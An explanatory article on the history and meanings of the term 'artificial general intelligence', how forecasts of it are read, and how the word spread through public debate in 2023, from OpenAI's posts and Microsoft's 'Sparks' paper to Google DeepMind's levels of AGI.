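# AGI hype in 2023 and the record of failed and overtaken AI predictions

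## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and where did the term come from?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. The word "general" distinguishes it from AI that does one job, such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. A general system would take on many kinds of task, including ones its designers had not foreseen. Researchers had used the term among themselves for about two decades before it entered public commentary in 2023, where people used it to mean very different things.

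Predictions of human-level AI go back to the 1950s, long before the term "artificial general intelligence" existed. Many of the predicted dates passed without it arriving, but in recent years AI has progressed faster than most forecasts. Whether a given prediction failed depends on what the speaker meant by words like "human-level" or "general", so the history of the term matters for judging these predictions.

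### One term, coined twice

The earliest known use of the term is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud argued that new technologies would destabilize relations between well-matched military powers. He worried most about microscopic machines that copy themselves, because a state that owned them could rearm within days. He thought advanced AI could have a similar effect without them, because people get tired, go home and resist senseless wars, which limits how much a country can build and how hard it can fight.

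Gubrud therefore needed a name for AI that could replace people anywhere in this process. *Nanotechnology and International Security* defines "advanced artificial general intelligence" as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", can reason with general knowledge, and can be used in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud added that such systems need not be conscious or resemble the brain, as long as they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

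Around 2002, the AI researcher and entrepreneur Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to broadly capable AI, provisionally titled "Real AI". In an August 2011 blog post, *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, Goertzel recalled that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the phrase but liked the alternatives less.

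Goertzel's later account is slightly different. In a 2020 interview, excerpted in AI Podcast Clips' *Origin of the term AGI (Ben Goertzel)*, he said that either Legg or Peter Voss, another contributor to the book, had suggested the term, and that each might believe he invented it. He also said he dropped "Real AI" partly because his own specialized work, on genomics data for example, was real too. In Google DeepMind's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg recalled suggesting to Goertzel that if generality was the point, the name should include the word "general".

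The hardcover of *Artificial General Intelligence* came out on 30 November 2006 with a copyright date of 2007, which explains why some sources give 2007. Goertzel gives 2005, which seems to be a slip of memory. Pei Wang (2007), who contributed to the book, also gives 2006 in an online introduction to the field with the same title.

Goertzel learned of Gubrud's earlier use of the term after the book was published. He wrote in his blog post that someone else had pointed him to the 1997 paper, but said in the interview that Gubrud had told him in person. In both accounts he accepted Gubrud's claim, and he joked that he was waiting for a Russian to turn up with a use from 1953. The blurb for another podcast episode, DeepMind's *The road to AGI*, credits Legg with coining the phrase. That is fair only if it refers to the second, independent coinage, which gave the research field its name.

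### Why "AI" was no longer enough

The founders of AI in the 1950s aimed to build thinking machines. According to Wang, mainstream research turned from general systems to special-purpose programs in the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the problem had proved so hard. By the time Goertzel and Pennachin were collecting chapters for their book, "AI" in practice meant those programs. In the opening chapter, *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, Pennachin and Goertzel called them "narrow AI" and gave chess-playing, medical diagnosis and theorem-proving as examples. They complained that work on the original goal had acquired a bad reputation, as if it were like building a perpetual motion machine.

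The futurist Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for roughly the same idea. Goertzel objected that the label's natural opposite, "weak AI", was an insulting name for some very good programs, and that philosophers already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. "AGI" also conveniently echoed the "g factor", the general ability that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

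Pennachin and Goertzel doubted that solving narrow problems one by one would add up to a general mind, because the best way to build a faculty in isolation often differs from the best way to build it into a whole. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, told Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term was "a pejorative" that separated researchers doing meaningful work from those wasting their time on games. She has a point about the outcome, since several of those narrow efforts later helped advance machine intelligence. But the complaint behind the new name described the field accurately, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who viewed the term more favorably, told the same magazine that "AGI" was an attempt to get back to the original goal.

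Legg had meant the phrase as the name of a field of study. People online soon began to ask when "AGI" would arrive, and the term then came to mean a kind of machine, he told Google DeepMind's interviewer. A field can do without a precise definition, and Wang and Goertzel, introducing a later volume, treated finding one as part of the field's work. But without a definition, nobody can tell whether AGI has arrived by a forecast date. Legg has conceded that he perhaps should have supplied a definition.

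### Competing definitions

The most influential definition comes from OpenAI, which would later release ChatGPT. Its charter, published in April 2018, commits the company to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (The Next Web, 2018) described this as a plan to make machines smarter than people. That description leaves out the distinctive part of the definition, which is about paid work and would cover a machine that did the work well, regardless of how it did it.

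The definition does not specify whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones, or how much work counts as "most". Read literally, it covers plumbing and nursing as well as office work, although many people who cite it mean only office work. According to press reports cited in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), a paper critical of the whole concept, OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a much cruder test, under which AGI would count as achieved only once OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. When Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, restated the company's aims in *Our principles*, he kept the mission of making AGI benefit everyone but did not define AGI.

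Surveys of AI researchers use a different term, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided. HLMI resembles OpenAI's AGI, and commentators often use the terms interchangeably, but "every task" is a much harder standard than "most" work. A system could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but fall short of HLMI because people still did some jobs better. A machine that matched a lawyer at ten times the lawyer's fee would also fall short, because HLMI must be cheaper than human workers. Surveys also ask about full automation of labor, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

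### Breadth and level of ability

Much of the confusion over these definitions comes from mixing up how many kinds of task a system can handle with how well it handles them. A pocket calculator is far better than any person at arithmetic but useless for anything else. The first version of ChatGPT, a large language model (an AI system that learns to predict text), would attempt almost anything that can be put into words, but often did no better than a beginner. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind created a grading scheme based on this distinction. Scientific American reported that they rated ChatGPT as "emerging AGI", meaning that it equalled or slightly beat an unskilled human over a wide range of nonphysical tasks.

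Goertzel had earlier made a similar distinction between the generality of an intelligence and its degree. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls these "versatility" and "proficiency", and requires an AI to match a well-educated adult in both. It proposes giving AI systems the kinds of tests that psychologists give people and combining the results into a score from 0 to 100%. The table shows what the main definitions require for generality and degree.

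| Definition | How broad? | How good? |
|---|---|---|
| *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997) | Essentially any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence | Rivals or surpasses the human brain |
| OpenAI's charter (2018) | Most economically valuable work | Better than humans |
| HLMI, in surveys | Every task | Better and cheaper than human workers, unaided |
| Legg's "minimal AGI", on Google DeepMind's podcast | The cognitive things people can typically do | As good as people typically are |
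| *A Definition of AGI* | The range of human cognitive skills | A well-educated adult |

A chess victory is evidence of how well a system performs, and fluent conversation on any subject is mostly evidence of how broad its abilities are. Neither is enough to establish whether a system is an AGI. Real systems also have uneven abilities, which a single label hides. Legg observed in December 2025 that AI could speak 150 languages but had trouble judging which of two cars in a picture was bigger when one was further away.

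Some psychologists reject the idea of general intelligence. Alison Gopnik, of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is "no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural", because different problems need different abilities and some of these abilities conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast but plan badly. Early users of the term had largely granted this. Pennachin and Goertzel wrote that human intelligence is "not all that general", because it relies on circuitry that evolved for things like vision and social life. This is a serious objection to any claim that generality is a single quantity, but a weaker one to definitions based on whether a machine can do a list of things people can do.

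### Timelines, and what "50% by 2047" asserts

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, given as a date or as probabilities spread over dates. Many timelines reach the public as a single median forecast, the year by which a forecaster, or the middle member of a group, gives the event a 50% chance of happening. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, cites 2047 as the median for HLMI in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers.

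A forecast of "50% by 2047" means that HLMI is as likely to arrive by the end of that year as to arrive later or never. It does not mean that HLMI will arrive in 2047, or that 2047 is the most likely year. The figure also doesn't show how the probability is spread over time. One forecaster might give 5% by 2030 and another 35%, and both could reach 50% in 2047. That difference matters to anyone planning for the next few years.

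An AGI timeline is also hard to interpret without its definition. In the same interview, Legg gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and put "full AGI", which would cover even the most extraordinary human achievements, within about a decade. He said that people whose dates differ from his often turn out to be using another definition and to agree with him about what will happen. Wording can change survey answers considerably, as the respondents' median date for full automation of labor was 69 years after their median for HLMI, although the two definitions are similar. Still, Sarma and colleagues concluded that definitions explain only part of the disagreement, since people with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different dates.

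A prediction needs a defined event, a date and a probability if anyone is to check it later. Gubrud raised the possibility that AI of the kind he defined "may be developed within the first few decades" of this century. That was reasonable in a paper about risks, but nobody can score the prediction. Its event is only roughly defined, "the first few decades" has no clear end, and "may" is compatible with any outcome. Legg's forecast for 2028 comes closer because it has a date and a probability, and he has described how he would test whether the event had happened. He would give the system a large set of tasks on which typical human performance is known, then let a team spend months looking for an ordinary cognitive task at which it fails.

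Even so, the result in 2028 will tell us little about Legg as a forecaster, because neither outcome can refute a forecast of 50%. We can test a forecaster's calibration, which is how well their stated confidence matches the results. About 70% of the things a forecaster gives a 70% chance should happen. This test requires many forecasts that have come due, and almost no forecasts of AGI itself have. Sarma and colleagues count this lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of the field. In practice, we can instead look at how the same people, or the same methods, did on shorter-term and smaller questions.

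### Hype, and the opposite error

Critics often describe talk of AGI as hype, and some object to the term itself. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) quotes the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, describing AGI as "purely a marketing term, disconnected from the research sphere". The history above does not support the claim that the term is disconnected from research, since researchers chose it for a book of research papers. Companies do now use it to sell things, but a speaker's motives are hard to establish, and a claim made to sell something can still be true.

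A more useful definition of hype is a public claim about a technology that is stronger than the evidence available when the speaker made it. Testing for hype requires the original wording, the date, and some idea of what was known then. Later events do not determine whether a claim was hype. A firm that announced in 2010, without evidence, that its software would soon write good essays was hyping, even though software eventually did. A careful forecaster who gave an 80% chance to an event that then failed to happen may have been unlucky.

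Forecasts can also underestimate the speed of progress. If someone gives an event a 5% chance of happening by a certain year and it happens, the error is as large as giving 95% to an event that doesn't. English has no word as handy as "hype" for underestimating progress, and the mistake attracts less ridicule, perhaps because a forecast of slow progress sounds prudent at the time. It can still do harm, because people who expect a technology in forty years have little reason to prepare for it to arrive in five.

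## How did AGI become a public word in 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reached a million users in as little as five days, according to *OpenAI founder Sam Altman says he can imagine ways that ChatGPT ‘breaks capitalism’* (Bove, 2023). The company had not expected this. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Forbes that "none of us were that enamored by it". In a post about the launch, blogger Simon Willison cites the Forbes report that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot that fall and revived it only when the alternatives failed to catch on among its own staff. Willison also quotes a researcher who found the response "overwhelming".

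Press coverage soon conflated ChatGPT, a product, with AGI, OpenAI's stated goal. In Bove's headline, Altman imagines that ChatGPT might break capitalism, but in the Forbes interview behind the story he had said this about AGI.

### OpenAI's post and the "Sparks" paper

On 24 February 2023 Altman published OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of intent for the public and governments. It uses the abbreviation "AGI" more than twenty times and defines it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This is looser than the definition in the OpenAI charter, which uses economically valuable work as the yardstick. Altman argued that people would adapt better to AGI if they met a series of weaker systems first, which also gave OpenAI a reason to keep releasing products. He promised independent audits and suggested that the leading developers might at some point agree to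 limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The post also includes caveats, among them that progress "could hit a wall" and that "most expert predictions have been wrong so far".

Scott Alexander, a blogger who often writes about AI risk, replied to OpenAI's post within a week in Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He compared it to an oil company promising to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. He complained that each impressive chatbot speeds up the race, leaving researchers less time to learn how to control such systems. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field, had moved from 2043 to 2031 in about a year, though Alexander suspected an overreaction. OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop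 competing with any safety-minded project that comes close to AGI first and to start helping it, and Alexander asked who would decide what counted as AGI. Another early response, *Don't "Plan for AGI" Yet* (Bashir, 2023), suggested giving up the term and "just saying what we mean".

OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger language model, on 14 March. About a week later, researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which argued that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete version of AGI. OpenAI had used the term for something it hoped to build, but the Microsoft researchers applied it to a system that paying customers were already using.

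On 27 March, the Twitter user siqichen (2023) wrote that OpenAI would finish training GPT-5 in December and expected it to achieve AGI. The user predicted a heated debate over whether GPT-5 had really achieved AGI, "which means it will". In May, Altman told the Senate under oath that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, which ruled out the rumored schedule.

### The warnings of March and April

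Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had collected 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among the best-known signatories. The letter never uses the abbreviation "AGI", though many people remember it as a warning about AGI. It spells out "artificial general intelligence" twice, once to refer to OpenAI's February post and once in a footnote giving the title of the Microsoft paper.

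The letter's own phrase was "human-competitive intelligence", and it said that AI systems were already becoming human-competitive at general tasks. A reader could accept that without believing that AGI was close. The letter also cited OpenAI's argument that independent review before training new systems might be important "at some point", and added, "That point is now."

The Future of Life Institute could not avoid the term AGI for long. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, answered two questions about hype, one of which was "What if I still think AGI is hype?" The institute replied that this was fine, since the scientists themselves disagreed, and that AI systems were growing more powerful whatever people called them. The FAQ describes AGI as AI that is "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task", a much higher standard than matching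 an ordinary person.

Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups, thought the term "AGI" was too weak. In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, a Financial Times essay published on 13 April, Hogarth (2023) asked companies to stop racing one another. He wrote that "a three-letter acronym doesn’t capture the enormity" of AGI, and called it "God-like AI" instead. He described a superintelligent computer that develops by itself and can transform the world around it. That goes well beyond the usual meaning of AGI, so a reader who first met the idea in this essay would have thought of it as superintelligence.

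Hogarth was more careful about timing. One researcher had told him that AGI could arrive at any time "from now onwards", but Al-Sibai, who covered the essay for Futurism, notes that Hogarth called this "not a universal view" and gave a range from a decade to half a century or more. The essay also reached people who didn't subscribe to the newspaper. Longreads' *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* (2023) recommended it, and the passage about the acronym appeared on the blog Prophecy Update (2023). It was apparently the most-read story on the newspaper's website for a time, according to a thread about the essay on the forum LessWrong (2023).

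### Altman in the Senate, and the extinction statement

On 16 May, Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry's claims. In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), Altman used AGI to explain why OpenAI existed and why a nonprofit controlled it. But he called the company's products "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and compared them to the auto-complete function on a phone.

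He kept to this division when answering questions. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing system he favored was meant for what might come "as we head towards artificial general intelligence", and that current models did not need it. He said that when OpenAI started, in 2015, it had been "very outside the Overton Window" to think AGI even possible, meaning that respectable people did not discuss it, but that this had "shifted a lot".

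Marcus raised the subject before Altman did and made the opposite point. He said that "we're not that close" to "so-called artificial general intelligence", "despite all of the media hype". But he expected AGI to replace a large fraction of human jobs when it came.

Two weeks later, on 30 May, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio all signed it. The statement refers to "AI" rather than AGI, which made it easier to sign for people who agreed about the danger but not about what would cause it.

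### September and November

On 18 September an anonymous Twitter account called "Jimmy Apples" posted that AGI had been "achieved internally". The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* traces the claim through the following week. Altman repeated it on 26 September in a comment on the Reddit forum r/singularity, hours after OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to "see, hear and speak". According to DailyAI, he soon edited the comment to say that he was "just memeing" and that when AGI did arrive "it will not be announced with a Reddit comment". Some users accused him of trolling people who were worried about the future.

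The joke worked because the forum's readers knew the word and nobody outside OpenAI could check the claim. When a similar rumor spread in January 2025, Altman told people to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*).

On 17 November OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. On 22 November Reuters reported that, before the dismissal, several researchers had written to the board about a discovery called Q*, which some at the company thought might be a breakthrough on the way to AGI. Reuters relied on unnamed sources and had not seen the letter. The system Reuters described could solve mathematics problems at the level of a grade-school pupil. Other reporters' sources said the board had never received such a letter.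 The report is therefore weak evidence about why the board acted and no evidence that OpenAI had built AGI.

The term mattered in this dispute because whether a technology counted as AGI could affect who controlled it, though most readers would not have known that. Alexander had pointed to this problem in March. Altman had told the Senate that OpenAI's directors had a legal duty to its mission of safe and beneficial AGI, and that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

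### How far did the word spread?

The term AGI spread less widely than this list of events suggests. In *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, Jonas Kaiser, who studies online communication at Suffolk University and Harvard, used the news database Media Cloud to chart how national US media referred to types of AI from November 2020 to November 2023. He reports that journalists typically wrote just "AI" and seldom specified AGI or generative AI, the kind of system that produces text or images. He argues that this misleads people, because decades of films have taught them to picture something like AGI when they hear "AI". A story about a chatbot can therefore leave them thinking about Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. In support, he notes that only 18% of Americans had used a large language model like ChatGPT, while more than half were concerned about AI.

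The count is good evidence of which words were used but weaker evidence of confusion, because it does not show what readers understood. People who have never used a chatbot can worry about AI for reasons unrelated to AGI, such as their jobs or faked images. "AI" was also often the right word, for example in a story that covered both medical software and chatbots. But Kaiser's description fits much of the year's coverage. On the Media's *Unpacking the Hype About the Thrills and Dangers of AI* (2023), a WNYC radio segment looking back on the first half of the year, covered ChatGPT, the open letter and the Senate hearing, and nobody in it said "AGI".

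Thirteen senators asked questions in the first round of the Senate hearing, and only Hirono said "AGI", after Altman had used the full term in answering her. The others talked about elections, copyright, jobs, privacy and children. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, quoted an old warning by Altman about "superhuman machine intelligence" and suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs.

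Headline writers seem to have doubted that the public knew the abbreviation "AGI". The Independent headlined its story on the Reddit joke *ChatGPT boss says he’s created human-level AI, then says he’s ‘just memeing’*, and used "AGI" only in the text below, where it explained the term.

By the end of 2023, people who followed AI closely were using the term "AGI" constantly, and the idea had reached a much larger audience, often under another name.

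### What different speakers gained from it

OpenAI had used the term AGI for years, but in 2023 it began to let the company present itself as careful about a powerful future technology while selling a modest present one. Slides by OpenAI (2023), which the US Department of Energy put on its website that October, describe the company's mission in terms of AGI but explain its technology as "foundation models" that learn from large amounts of data. Altman's proposal to the Senate made a similar division, with strict licensing for the strongest systems and lighter rules for the rest. That would have delayed the heaviest obligations, but it was also defensible, since rules designed for the most powerful models could crush small companies and open-source projects.

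Many people suspected that the warnings were advertising. The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked in its headline whether the extinction statement was a marketing ploy. Alexander quoted the writer Brian Chau, who argued that a company calling itself dangerous makes the same point as one calling itself exciting, but sounds modest instead of boastful. Will Oremus of the Washington Post told On the Media's listeners to be wary of the "hero narrative" in which the man building the leading systems also saves everyone from them.

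Alexander doubted the most cynical reading because OpenAI had talked about safety since its founding in 2015, when it had no product to sell. Marcus, who had little reason to flatter Altman, sat next to him at the hearing and told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was "very apparent physically". But a person's manner is weak evidence of his motives, and sincere fear is compatible with commercial advantage.

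Investors also stood to gain from the belief that AGI was near, because it helped make sense of prices that would otherwise have looked absurd. Inflection AI, a start-up about a year old, was valued at $4 billion after it raised $1.3 billion in June. Hogarth's essay surely drew attention to a field in which he had invested, but he was asking companies to slow down, which would not obviously have helped his investments.

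The term AGI was useful to people warning of danger because the companies themselves used it. The Future of Life Institute could point out that building human-level AI was the labs' "stated goal", so it did not need to persuade anyone that they were trying. But using the companies' term also let opponents dismiss the warning as part of the hype.

AGI became a convenient target for critics, some of whom also thought the subject drew attention away from existing problems. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained that companies now voicing concern about "sentient AI" had shown none about "real harms that have already manifested".

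### The skeptics in Wired and The Register

Venkatasubramanian was speaking to WIRED for *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?*, published on 20 April 2023. The article noted that the term had no concrete definition and that Altman's phrase "generally smarter than humans" would make it hard to know whether anyone had achieved AGI. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab Cohere for AI, thought it very unlikely that researchers would be able to check a box after a single event and declare AGI achieved.

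A Wired reporter also tested GPT-4 by asking for ten six-letter words with "k" as the third letter. The chatbot offered words like "Skater" and "Market", then apologized and produced another faulty list. This was fair evidence against the view that passing a bar exam proved general ability. It was weaker evidence about how far away AGI was, because language models process text in chunks rather than single letters, which makes spelling puzzles hard for them. Allyson Ettinger, a language researcher at the University of Chicago, said that fluent text does not prove that a system reasons as people do, and that researchers were still studying how far such systems do.

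The article was meant to clarify the term AGI, but it added to the confusion by discussing for several paragraphs whether chatbots might be conscious or want to be alive. Hardly any definition of AGI requires this, and Gubrud had ruled it out as a condition in 1997.

The Register, a British technology news site, consulted cognitive scientists. Its article, *Artificial General Intelligence remains a distant dream despite LLM boom* (Clark, 2023), published on 4 July, begins with a tweet by Yale economist Jason Abaluck, who said that anyone who did not think AGI was coming soon needed to explain why they knew better than expert AI researchers. This was an argument from authority, but the experts disagreed. The article also wrongly treats AGI as another name for the philosophers' "strong AI" and so dates the concept to 1980.

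Andrea Martin, who leads a research group on language at the Max Planck Society, called AGI a "red herring". She objected to the idea of general intelligence in people as well as machines, because in her view it means only that scores on one test predict scores on another. Tali Sharot, a neuroscientist at University College London, disagreed in part. She said that language models have some intelligence if it is defined as the ability to acquire knowledge and skills, but she did not believe that they think.

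Caswell Barry, who studies memory at the same university, had a more practical doubt. OpenAI had already used a large share of the text on the internet and could not easily find ten times more, so its method might stop producing better models. He saw "no solid indications" that GPT-4 could form abstract concepts and work with them. Developers have since found other ways to improve their models, and later systems have made that judgment out of date. Martin's objection does not depend on how well a model performs, so it applies as much to the most capable systems of 2026 as it did to GPT-4. Altman later conceded part of the skeptics' case, writing in *Three Observations* in February 2025 that "AGI is a weakly defined term".

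## What did people mean in 2023 when they said AGI was near or already here?

In 2023, researchers at Microsoft reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4, two well-known computer scientists announced that AGI had already arrived, and a team at Google DeepMind gave such chatbots the lowest of its five grades of AGI. All three groups were judging much the same software, and they disagreed less about what it could do than about how much a machine must do to count as AGI.

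### Microsoft's experiments with GPT-4

AI researchers usually measure progress with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare systems. Microsoft's team, led by Sébastien Bubeck, decided that benchmarks would not work for GPT-4. Bubeck explained why in Microsoft Research's *AI Frontiers* (2023), a podcast interview from the month the paper came out. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's training data, so the model might already have seen the answers. Google had hidden a code in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, to guard against this, and GPT-4 knew the code. Bubeck also thought the existing tests were too easy for GPT-4.

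Bubeck and his colleagues instead made up questions they thought nobody had asked before. Bubeck was most struck when he asked for a unicorn in TikZ, a language mathematicians use for diagrams, and GPT-4 wrote code that drew an abstract but recognizable animal with a horn and a tail. He reasoned that nobody would bother to draw a unicorn in TikZ, so GPT-4 could not have copied one. The team then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did, according to Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report. The repair is better evidence than the drawing, because GPT-4 had to work out from the remaining code where the horn belonged.

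Other questions combined subjects that rarely appear together. The team asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many primes, and for a letter in which Gandhi supports an electron for US president. They also asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. GPT-4 suggested spacing the eggs in three rows on the book and laying the laptop on top. Bubeck and his colleagues believed such answers showed a "deep and flexible understanding" of human concepts and skills.

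*Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), a paper on GPT-4, took its definition of intelligence from a 1997 editorial, according to the show notes for *A GPT-4 Fanfiction Novella* (2023), an episode of a podcast critical of AI hype. The editorial reprinted a statement that 52 researchers signed in 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, a book that claimed links between race and intelligence. The signatories described intelligence as a very general mental ability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning from experience.

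GPT-4 did not fully meet this definition, by Bubeck's own account. He would give it a short sum and ask which digit to change to get a particular new result. A person would try the digits one by one, but GPT-4 guessed. A language model writes one word at a time and treats what it has already written as part of the text to continue, so after a wrong guess GPT-4 made more mistakes in justifying it. It also could not learn from experience in any lasting way, because every session started from nothing. And it made things up. When the team asked where the McDonald's was at Seattle's airport, it answered gate C2, but the right answer was B3.

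The editorial's list includes both planning and learning from experience, so the claim that GPT-4 was an early and incomplete AGI depended heavily on the word "incomplete". Bubeck accepted that GPT-4 was AGI only in lowercase, and said that it would qualify for capitals if it had memory and learning. Marcus asked in his newsletter whether a calculator could also be an early and incomplete AGI. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, which could attempt almost any task that people can put into words, but Marcus was right that "incomplete" has no lower limit. Bubeck suggested that proving a theorem no human could prove would be a less ambiguous sign of intelligence. GPT-4 could not do this, though later systems have.

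Nobody outside the companies could check the paper's results, because the team had tested an early version of GPT-4, before OpenAI trained it to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Subscribers could ask the public version the same questions, but Microsoft said that version was less powerful, so a poor answer would not refute the paper. Marcus also objected that without the training data, researchers could not tell whether GPT-4 had worked out an answer or remembered it. The computer scientist Ernie Davis had told him that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to the training data, so a new question might not stay new for long.

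Maarten Sap, of Carnegie Mellon University, accused big companies of turning research papers into "PR pitches", and noted that Bubeck's team had called its own approach subjective and informal. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, saw "some interesting phenomena" in the paper followed by "some really over-the-top claims", according to Siebel School's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023). That verdict seems fair, because the examples are real evidence that GPT-4 could combine ideas in new ways, but a collection of striking answers does not show how often it gave poor ones. Ece Kamar, who also worked at Microsoft, said the behavior was "not always consistent". Bubeck and Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, said they had chosen the word "sparks" because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

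### The claim that AGI had arrived

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig made the much stronger claim that language models such as ChatGPT had already achieved the most important parts of AGI. Their essay in the magazine Noema was titled *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. Agüera y Arcas was a vice president at Google, and Norvig, a former research director there, had co-written one of the field's most influential textbooks.

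In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig compared language models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine they called the first true general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but unlike earlier machines, it could be programmed for many kinds of calculation. According to *Peter Norvig*, a Decision Management Community blog post, Norvig wrote on LinkedIn that AGI "is not solved, but it has arrived", as powered flight had at Kitty Hawk in 1903.

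Their argument rests on the contrast between narrow and general systems. A language model can respond on any topic that people have written about online, in dozens of languages, and some models also handle images and sound. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig particularly emphasized in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt alone. For example, a user can explain that "equiantonyms" are pairs of opposite words with the same number of letters, and then ask for some.

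Bubeck had named learning as one of the main things GPT-4 lacked, while here two other experts named it as one of the main achievements of such models. Both claims were right, because GPT-4 could use an explanation during a conversation but did not retain it afterward.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig proposed that a system is general if it performs competently at almost any information task that people can do, as long as someone can state the task and its answer in ordinary language and measure the result. They admitted that the models of the time invented scholarly citations and court cases, made simple arithmetic mistakes and were not ready to practice law or medicine despite passing the exams. But they argued that fixing every flaw, including those that people share, would mean building a superintelligence.

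This is the weakest step in the essay. People usually asked whether a model was as reliable as a competent person, not whether it was perfect, and a lawyer who invented court cases as readily as ChatGPT did would soon lose their job.

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggested four reasons why most commentators would not admit that AGI existed: healthy doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of intelligence, a wish to keep human beings special, and worry about the economic consequences. They also distinguished two kinds of criticism. Some critics say that a system counts as intelligent only if engineers build it in a certain way, for instance to manipulate explicit symbols by rules. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig rejected this because they thought passing a good test should be enough. Other critics predict that a method will not work, and tests can show whether they are right. But the essay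 reports no new tests, and Agüera y Arcas and Norvig conceded that exam results were a poor guide because developers often tuned their models to the questions.

### Google DeepMind's grid

A few weeks later, *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), proposed grades to replace the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI. Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI two decades earlier, was a co-author. He and his co-authors reviewed nine existing definitions and drew principles from them. They would judge a system by what it can do, not by how it works or whether it is conscious. They would count an ability even if nobody had put it to use, would not require physical tasks, and would test systems on work that people value in real life.

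The resulting grid rates systems by performance and generality. Above the lowest grade, it compares them with adults who have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare an AI only with people fluent in English. To earn a grade as a general system, an AI must perform at that level on most cognitive tasks. The grid's examples date from late 2023.

| Performance | Narrow: a clearly defined task or set of tasks | General: a wide range of nonphysical tasks, including learning new skills |
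|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | Calculator software, compilers | Computing with people in the loop, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1. Emerging: equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based systems, such as SHRDLU | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent: at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson; the best language models on some tasks | Not yet achieved |
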